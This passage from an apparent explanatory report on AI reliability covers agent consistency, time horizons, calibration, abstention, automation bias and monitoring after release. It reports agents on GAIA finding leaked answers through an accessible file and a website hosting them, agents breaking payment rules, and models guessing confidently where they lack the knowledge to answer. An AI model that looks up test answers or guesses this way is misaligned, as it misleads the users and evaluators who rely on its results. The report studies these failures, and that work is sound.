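The scales affect how large the gap looks. Accuracy on the leaderboard runs from 16.7% to 80%, while the overall reliability score runs from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability has less room to rise because even weak agents score well on some of its parts. The worst agent is about four times as far from a perfect score as the best in accuracy, and a little over twice as far in reliability. Reliability still lags, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

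Consistency was one of the weak points. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again under the same conditions. They tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The cost of a task also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more from run to run.

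Most agents were robust to failing tools and changed formats, but rewording the instructions affected some models much more than others. The leaderboard's scores for rewording run from 0.76 to 0.96, so one agent lost about a quarter of its successes and another lost almost none. The losses were greater on GAIA than on the airline tasks. An agent can take only a few kinds of action on the airline tasks, so a slight misreading does limited damage, but on the open web it can start the agent on an entirely different search.

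The good results with failing tools may be partly due to a mild test. The researchers set 20% of tool calls to fail, but in the code they published, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries would fail for only about one in ten of these calls (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would receive an error in roughly 2% of its calls. A company whose tools fail more often than that should run its own test.

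The agents' confidence matches their average success rate better than it used to, but it still predicts poorly which tasks will fail. Recent models also broke fewer rules. The share of tasks without a violation ranges from 67% for the worst agent on the leaderboard to 99% for the best. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, a serious weakness in an agent that handles payments.

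### Corrections and limits

The airline results come from only 26 tasks. The set originally had 50, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong answers in the answer key. With 26 tasks, an agent's 80% success rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Running each task five times does little to narrow that margin.

Some agents could also find the answers to GAIA. According to Princeton University, the correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, and the names of other files revealed which benchmark it was taking. In many cases the agent went straight to a website that hosted the answers. The researchers closed all three routes before the final version. They also found that the agents had failed every task with an Excel file because software was missing. Testers should read the records of some runs, because neither leaked answers nor missing software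 is visible in a success rate.

To work as an agent, a model needs software that gives it tools and passes results back and forth. The researchers used one such setup for each set of tasks, and another might have given different results. They plan to test widely used setups such as Claude Code.

The temperature setting may have affected the comparison between old and new models. The researchers set it to zero where they could, but reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users change it. These models ran with their makers' default settings, which probably involve some randomness. Since most of them are recent, that randomness could have hidden some of the newer models' improvement in consistency.

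Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that none of the twelve measures shows whether an agent is reliable in the engineering sense. They argue that nobody can yet calculate a general-purpose agent's chance of working without failure, because its tasks are open-ended and people disagree about what counts as a failure. That is true of an agent that can do anything on the web, but an airline knows what its customers ask for and which refunds its rules allow, so it can set a reliability requirement and test an agent against it.

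The results in Princeton University's tracker end with the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The university had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8 when it updated the tracker. Companies have since released considerably more capable models. It is not yet known whether they are also more consistent, so a buyer should not assume either answer.

### Whether better models make separate measures unnecessary

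An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can be fully confident without ever being wrong. One could therefore argue that developers should focus on making models more capable and not work on reliability separately.

Rabanser and colleagues reply in an appendix that this is correct only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Researchers also keep making harder tests as models improve. Below 100%, accuracy alone doesn't show how well an agent copes with rewording, or whether it always fails on the same tasks, in which case its owner could fix the problem or give those tasks to a person.

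The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. Suppose an agent runs 100 tasks five times each. At 80% accuracy, it fails 100 of the 500 runs. Those failures could all be on the same 20 tasks, or there could be one on every task, so the share of tasks it gets right every time could be anywhere from zero to 80%. At 99% accuracy, it fails only five runs, so it must get at least 95 tasks right every time. A separate measure of consistency is therefore very informative for today's leaderboard, where the best accuracy is 80%, but would be much less informative at 99%.

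But even 99% accuracy does not limit how serious the failures are. An airline that processes 10,000 refunds a day would still get 100 of them wrong, and each error could be for $5 or $5,000. In their newsletter post, Rabanser and colleagues say that for agents that act alone where the stakes are high, reliability stops being a separate problem once accuracy reaches 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level.

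That is a judgement, and they admit they could be wrong. They say that extending the trend in the preprint's scores in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability within three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

They also accept that some people don't want consistency. A program that suggests story ideas would be useless if it suggested the same ones every time. They think the reliability required of an agent should depend on how much it does alone. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

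### How long a task agents can complete

METR measures how success changes with the length of a task. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do the tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon is likely to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. This does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, as agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

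The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong. If GPT-5 made unrepaired errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80% horizon would be about 44 minutes. The measured horizon is probably shorter because some short tasks are also too hard for GPT-5.

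METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, although many buyers would find it the most useful. Measuring it would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute. That estimate is too far outside the measurements to rely on, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what an agent can be trusted to do unsupervised.

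The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in early 2026 METR estimated it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, warns against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The best models were solving nearly all the tasks, so the test could barely measure differences between them. By May 2026, METR had posted a notice on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

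The human times are uncertain too. METR (2026) timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make any single horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's data are therefore much better evidence that agents are improving fast than that a particular agent can do a 12-hour task.

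Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A tenfold increase in task length from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes is in the range where difficulty hardly rises, so a small change in success rate could change the horizon a lot.

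In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Some of them still grow exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on tasks where no program can check the result. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. This fits the role of repair in long tasks, since an agent can use a failed test to correct its code but has no similar signal when an idea is bad.

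Horizons on everyday work may be far shorter than METR's. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures OpenAI and Google published on their internal work with an extrapolation of METR's results to newer models. For the best models of September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and nine minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

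Part of this gap may come from the comparison. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours, and real work can include requests that nobody could fulfil, an objection Naam also discusses. But METR says that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. It also says that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. A company that wants to give an agent a day's work should therefore test it on several days' worth of the company's own work.

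## Handling likely errors: confidence, abstention and human review

Some errors will remain however long a system is tested. Under the European guidelines of 2019, a system that can't avoid occasional errors should indicate how likely they are. A doctor who sees that the wrist program has only 60% confidence in its result for an image can look again or order a scan. This helps only if the 60% is roughly right, the program's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, and the doctor can do better than the program on the doubtful images.

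### Where a confidence figure comes from

A program that classifies images already produces a score for each possible answer. With a language model, the simplest method is to ask it for its confidence as a percentage along with the answer. A developer who can see the model's internal calculations can instead use the probability the model gave to the words it chose, but companies that sell models often hide these calculations. A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, which takes more computation.

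Someone has to compare a model's stated confidence percentages with actual results before relying on them. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which these percentages were often too high. If a chatbot is right only 80% of the time when it states 95%, the developer can display 80% instead. This correction, known as recalibration, requires at least a few hundred cases with known answers. Those cases must resemble the ones the chatbot handles in use, because a correction based on one kind of question may be wrong for another.

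### Calibration error and the Brier score, on ten cases

Two chatbots each name the most likely diagnosis in the same ten cases, and each gets seven right. Chatbot A states 90% confidence in six answers, all of which are right, and 30% confidence in the other four, one of which is right. Chatbot B states 70% confidence in all ten.

To find the **calibration error**, a tester groups the answers by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For A, this is 0.6 × |0.90 − 1.00| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.25| = 0.08. B has one group with no gap, so its calibration error is 0.

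The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A's score is (6 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.7² + 3 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.082. B's is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. Lower is better for both measures.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.082 | 0.21 |
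| AUROC of the confidence | 0.93 | 0.5 |

B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding its mistakes. A doctor can find all three of A's errors by rechecking its four doubtful answers, but must recheck all ten cases to be sure of finding all of B's. The AI agents described in the previous section had a milder form of B's problem.

Ten cases are far too few to measure calibration. If each answer A gave at 90% confidence really had a 90% chance of being right, A would still get all six right 53% of the time, so its calibration error may be pure chance. Even 100 answers at 90% confidence leave a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The calibration error also depends on how the tester groups the answers. The Brier score requires no grouping, and a system gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. But the score mixes calibration with accuracy,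 so a tester should report accuracy next to it.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to compare 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Fifty of the questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Anyone who guesses at random and always states 25% can expect a score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, mainly because it was far too confident on questions about physical scenes and the exact wording of books.

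Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. The volunteer's result is more impressive because they got only 70.5% of the answers right, against 82.7% for Gemini. Using overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer would have given the volunteer a score of 0.21 and Gemini 0.14, so the volunteer was much better at telling their own right answers from wrong ones. However, these results include only one person, and companies have since released newer models.

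### Sending the least confident cases to people

Suppose a hospital's system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong. The hospital sends the 200 cases with the lowest confidence to doctors, and these include 60 of the 100 errors.

| | Cases | System's errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Sent to doctors | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Left to the system | 800 | 40 | 5% |

Abstention halves the error rate on the cases that the system still decides. If its confidence figure were like chatbot B's, the 200 cases it abstains on would be a random fifth of the total and contain about 20 errors. The system would then make about 80 errors in the other 800 cases, which is still 10%. If the figure ranked the cases perfectly, all the errors would be among the 200, and the system would make none in the cases it decides.

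The error rate for all 1,000 patients also depends on the doctors. If they get 15% of their 200 cases wrong, that adds 30 errors to the system's 40, for a total of 7%. If they get 30% wrong, the total is 10%, and the reviews the hospital paid for have not reduced the error rate. Since images that are hard for the program tend to be hard for doctors too, the hospital should measure the doctors' error rate on these cases in particular.

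The hospital can refer every case below a certain confidence instead of a fixed share of cases. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and a referral scores 0. If the probability of being right is p, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is above 0 when p is above L / (1 + L). That threshold is 75% if an error loses 3 points and 90% if it loses 9. This method needs well-calibrated confidence, whereas referring the least confident 20% only requires that confidence ranks the cases well. The number of referrals can also vary from day to day, for example from 50 to 400.

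### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a system's scores into a list of answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. It works with any model, even a badly calibrated one. A hospital could apply it to a program that chooses between several diagnoses:

1. Collect 99 cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training the program.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the program assigned to the true diagnosis. If it gave a real fracture 70%, the score is 0.3.
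3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, which might be 0.85. (With n cases, it is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.)
4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis whose score would be 0.85 or lower, which means a probability of at least 15%.

If the program gives a patient a 70% chance of a fracture, 20% of a sprain and 10% of arthritis, its list of likely diagnoses is "fracture or sprain", and a doctor has to decide between them. If it gives a 95% chance of a fracture, the list has only one entry, and the hospital might let the program decide.

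The 90% comes from counting positions. If the new patient is from the same population as the other 99, the new score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the sorted order. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list includes the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even for a poor program, though its lists will be longer.

The guarantee is an average over all patients. If one patient in ten is a child, the lists could include the right diagnosis for 94% of adults and only 54% of children. It is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases that the hospital might have collected. The coverage from any one set could easily be as low as 84% or as high as 95%, and a larger set would narrow that range.

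A related method guarantees a limit on wrong answers by letting a model abstain. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* points out that the limit applies to all questions, including those the model doesn't answer, so the error rate among the answers it gives can be higher. For example, if the guarantee is that at most 5% of 1,000 questions will get a wrong answer, and the model answers only 200, up to 50 of those answers (25%) could be wrong.

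All of this assumes that the new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that the scores give no clue to which case came last. Distribution shift breaks that assumption. If the hospital buys a scanner that produces blurrier images and the true diagnosis now scores above 0.85 for 30% of patients, the lists will include it only 70% of the time, while the screen still displays 90%. Collecting another 99 cases from the new scanner restores the guarantee and takes much less work than retraining, but someone must first notice the change.

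### Why language models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are scored like students on an exam where a blank answer earns no points but a guess might. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

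Two models from OpenAI illustrate the problem. The figures, from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), are for SimpleQA, a set of factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

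Scoring only partly explains these errors. A model first learns to predict text, and no pattern in the text can reveal a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to abstain on those birthdays, but accuracy scores discourage abstaining.

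*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests a simple remedy for hallucination on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The published scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Judged by accuracy alone, the remedy made GPT-5 worse. When the questions stated how much credit an abstention would earn, the remedy improved the scores of all four models.

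The experiment shows that accuracy scoring penalizes a useful remedy. It doesn't show that this scoring caused the guessing, since that would require training the same model under different scoring rules. But the models were clearly too willing to answer. Kalai and colleagues also scored them with 3 or 9 points deducted for each error, and stated the penalty in the question. Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

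### How often models abstain when they should

The best models have improved a lot since then. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining neither raises nor lowers it. At launch, the best models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This version leaves out the questions that had become too easy.

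Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, which implies that it gets about 12% wrong and gives no full answer to the other 9%. It therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, a share that Artificial Analysis calls the hallucination rate. The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 8% for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model doesn't need much knowledge to have a low rate. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no knowledge of Māori, which can decline a question in that language, while a model with a little knowledge of it has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

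Some questions have no answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions that a model should decline to answer, including these. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning made abstention 24% worse on average. These models are now old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

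Some evidence suggests that models contain the information they need to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones, but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models abstained more often on questions they had answered wrongly than on those they had answered correctly, in all 16 combinations of model and question set.

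Telling a model how sure it must be before it answers doesn't always work. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or the words "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%, but raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more when the required confidence rose, so this weakness may be limited to small models.

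Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, using software that recalibrated the model's confidence and withheld any answer below the threshold. With this method, raising the threshold always reduces the number of answers. But when Moon recalibrated on one set of trivia questions and tested on another, the method did worse at the 75% threshold than simply offering the option "I abstain". Buyers who want a chatbot to abstain should therefore test it on their own questions and check whether it abstains on the ones it would have got wrong.

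### Reviewers who follow wrong advice

A system that abstains passes doubtful cases to a person. Many hospitals have a person review every case, assuming the reviewer will catch any errors the system makes. But reviewers may miss errors if they trust the machine too much, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, such as putting a healthy wrist in a cast because the program flagged it, from errors of omission, such as missing a fracture because the program didn't flag it.

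In the clearest experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
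|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The table has no figures for radiologists working without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of these errors they would have made anyway.

The middle column matters too. If inexperienced radiologists behaved the same way with a program that was right in 950 of 1,000 cases, they would correct about 10 of its 50 errors and overrule about 190 of its right answers, raising the error rate from 5% to 23%. Radiologists would probably behave differently with a program they had used for a year, and the experiment's rating scale leaves some room for opinion. But reviewers improve the result only if they correct more answers than they spoil, which is a good reason to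 send them only the cases where the system is weakest.

Other studies found the same pattern. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which correct AI advice made 223 health professionals far more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. Trainees and non-specialists were more likely to agree with a wrong answer, and people deferred more when an answer was hard to check. Explanations from the AI did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong answers. Overreliance is not universal, though, since judges often ignored the risk scores they received.

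### People who did worse than the chatbot alone

Many people who use a chatbot for medical advice have no reviewer except themselves. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK written descriptions of medical problems and asked them to imagine having them at home. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search.

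| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

When the chatbots received the full description, they named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. In conversations with people, this fell to between 66% and 73%, partly because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message had only some of the necessary facts, and in nine of those the person never supplied the rest. About half of the people who were told of a relevant condition didn't include it in their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only a third of these were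 correct, so people had to choose between them without medical training.

The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, and the three models date from 2024. Newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 did best of three newer chatbots on patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three rated some cases as less urgent than they were. That study tested the chatbots without patients. Bean and colleagues found that neither exam questions nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how well real people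 would do, so a company that sells a chatbot to the public has to test it with members of the public.

### When the pairing helped

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either their usual references alone or those references plus a language model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the doctors with the model had a median score of 76% on written cases, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

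*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a newer trial with a better result. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In a random selection, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors' final list of up to three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Consultations took about 11% longer with the assistant.

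The assistant also ran in the background when the doctors could not see it. When its main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis, as did 38.8% of those who didn't. The difference may be due to chance. If it is real, about two thirds of the shared errors would have happened anyway, because the case misled both the doctor and the assistant, which is when a second opinion is least useful.

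One likely reason for the better result is that the assistant heard the whole consultation. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial had to decide when to consult the model and what to type, as did the members of the public in Bean and colleagues' study. It was also easier to show an improvement in the Spanish study, because its unassisted doctors could not look anything up, while those in the American trial could. The gain could be smaller in an ordinary clinic, since the Spanish study used deliberately difficult cases and the company that makes the assistant took part in it.

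The Swedish breast screening trial described earlier is stronger evidence that people and AI can perform well together. A trained radiologist can quickly check the areas marked by the trial's AI program, but a patient reading a chatbot's list of diagnoses has nothing comparable to check.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which the notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who didn't. The paper takes this as evidence that the doctors didn't copy the chatbot's assessments, but the result doesn't show that they would have caught a dangerous one.

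A hospital can measure this directly by mixing cases with known wrong suggestions into the reviewers' normal work, with their consent and without affecting real patients. The share they catch is the figure to use when calculating the final error rate.

### Fallback plans

Sometimes the system abstains and the reviewer can't decide either. The European guidelines give two examples of a fallback plan: switching from a statistical method to fixed rules, and asking a human operator before continuing. Neither is enough if the operator is the same reviewer who couldn't decide.

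The plan then needs a default action for undecided cases, and the best default is usually the easiest to undo. If neither the program nor the doctor can tell whether a scaphoid (a wrist bone) is broken, the doctor can put the wrist in a cast or splint and take another image in about two weeks, when a fracture is often easier to see. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency should probably keep paying while an official checks the records, because a family that loses its income may lose its home before anyone corrects the mistake.

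A missing response should never count as a decision. Michigan's unemployment agency treated a missing reply as proof of fraud, and a hospital would make a similar mistake if its software marked an image as normal because no radiologist had opened it within a day. The plan for human review should name the person who gets the case next, set a deadline, and state what happens to the patient in the meantime. It also has to match the number of cases staff can review. If reviewers can handle 100 cases a day and the system refers 200, the queue will grow until reviewers start approving cases without reading them.

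A chatbot for the public often has no human reviewer. It can ask for missing information, and if the answer doesn't rule out a medical emergency, it should direct the person to emergency care or a staffed telephone line. This will send some people to hospital unnecessarily, so the company should count those cases as well as the emergencies the chatbot misses. An AI agent that handles payments can stop before the transfer, leaving the account unchanged.

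Staff also need to be able to work without the system when it is down. A radiologist who has relied on its marks for three years may have become slower or less accurate without them. A hospital can test for this by switching the system off for a planned day, with extra staff on duty, and comparing the results with those of a normal day.

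## Watching performance after release

A hospital that has tested its wrist program, set a threshold and written a fallback plan knows only how the program performed on the test patients. Next year's patients, scanners or software may differ, and the screen will look the same even if the program makes twice as many mistakes. The hospital therefore has to keep checking the program for as long as anyone uses it.

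### Why a system that passed its tests can get worse

One cause is a change in the patients. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues studied 24 American hospitals in the weeks around their first Covid-19 cases in 2020. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients than before, but Epic's first sepsis model raised 43% more alerts, and the share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Part of that rise was probably justified, because the remaining patients were sicker. But severe Covid-19 can resemble bacterial sepsis, and the model's training data ended in 2015.

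The way data is recorded can change too. In 2008 a Boston hospital replaced the software that stored its intensive-care records. Bret Nestor and colleagues later trained a model on the older records to predict which patients would die, and its AUROC fell by 0.29 on records from after the switch. The new software stored the same measurements under different codes, so many of the model's inputs were missing. When the researchers grouped the codes into medical concepts such as heart rate, the AUROC fell by only 0.06.

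Updates by the supplier are a third cause. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming agent, telling it to keep answers short. The line had passed several weeks of internal tests. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after release. Two changes in March had also made the product worse. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and the other had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions.

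Finally, people may put a system to a new use, like the clinic that used fracture flags to choose patients for surgery. Measurements of the damage are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which matched 903 devices with safety reports from the United States and Europe. Manufacturers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem (39%), compared with 4% of the rest. But usage problems include ordinary mistakes, and the reported problem may not have caused the recall. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) found user error listed as the root cause of only 2 of 162 recalls.

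### A hosted model that got worse in August 2025

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier can change how it runs without changing the model's name. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes problems with several Claude models in August and September 2025.

On 5 August a fault began sending about 0.8% of the requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made the error much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got consistently poor service while others noticed nothing.

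Two more faults appeared in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other dropped the most probable next word from consideration under certain conditions, so the same request could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic fixed or reversed most of the changes in early September, about a month after the first fault.

Users noticed the decline in Claude's quality before Anthropic did. The company's tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and nobody had a clear way to connect the complaints with recent changes. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

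This is the company's own account, but it had little reason to exaggerate its failures. Outsiders cannot check its statement that it never lowers quality because of heavy demand. A customer can partly protect itself by testing the system every day on a few hundred of its own questions with known answers.

### What to log and track

NIST's *Measure*, part of a guide to its risk framework, advises organisations to set acceptable limits for performance, decide what to do when a system goes beyond them, and compare results from before and after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues draw on three workshops and a literature review to list the gaps and open questions in how to monitor deployed systems.

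For each case, the hospital should log the time, the software version, the threshold, the input or a link to it, the output and the confidence. It should also log when a doctor saw the result, what the doctor decided, and the true outcome once it is known. The hospital needs the version to connect a fall in accuracy with an update, and the time to tell whether a doctor ordered antibiotics before or after an alert. Because these logs contain sensitive data, the hospital has to decide who may read them and how long to keep them.

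A missed fracture can take weeks to discover, and a prediction that someone will reoffend can take two years to check. In the meantime, the hospital can track other signs of trouble.

| What to track | Possible warning |
|---|---|
| Inputs | A blood test missing for 5% of patients is now missing for 40% |
| Patients and equipment | Twice as many children, or a new scanner |
| Outputs | The program flags 26% of patients instead of 18% |
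| Confidence | The program refers twice as many cases to doctors |
| Staff | Doctors overrule more flags, or complain more |

Small changes in the number of patients flagged are usually due to chance. If the wrist program flags 18% of patients and a hospital has 500 a week, the program will flag about 90 of them. If only chance is affecting the count, it will almost always fall between 64 and 116. A count of 130 needs an explanation, but it may be that more people broke their wrists in an icy week.

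The number of patients flagged can stay the same while the program becomes less accurate. If, in every 100 patients, the program starts to miss three more fractures and wrongly flag three more healthy wrists, it will still flag 18 patients, but its accuracy will drop from 90% to 84%. Somebody therefore has to check actual cases to detect the change.

### Which cases to check

The hospital should check the program's results for a random sample of all patients, including those it didn't flag. If radiologists review only the flagged images, they will find false alarms but never a missed fracture. They should read the sampled images without seeing the program's result, since people tend to agree with a suggestion. The hospital can add extra cases from small groups, such as children or patients at a clinic with an old scanner, but must give these cases less weight when it calculates overall accuracy.

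To find out why performance has dropped, a hospital also needs to run a fixed set of old images through the program after every update. If results on the old images get worse, the program has changed. If they stay the same while results on new patients get worse, the patients, the equipment or the way staff record data has probably changed.

### Noticing a fall from 90% to 85%

Suppose the program's accuracy drops from 90% to 85%, and a radiologist checks 250 randomly chosen cases. At 90% accuracy we expect 25 errors, and at 85% we expect 37 or 38. Chance moves these counts by about five or six either way, so the hospital needs an alarm level between the two.

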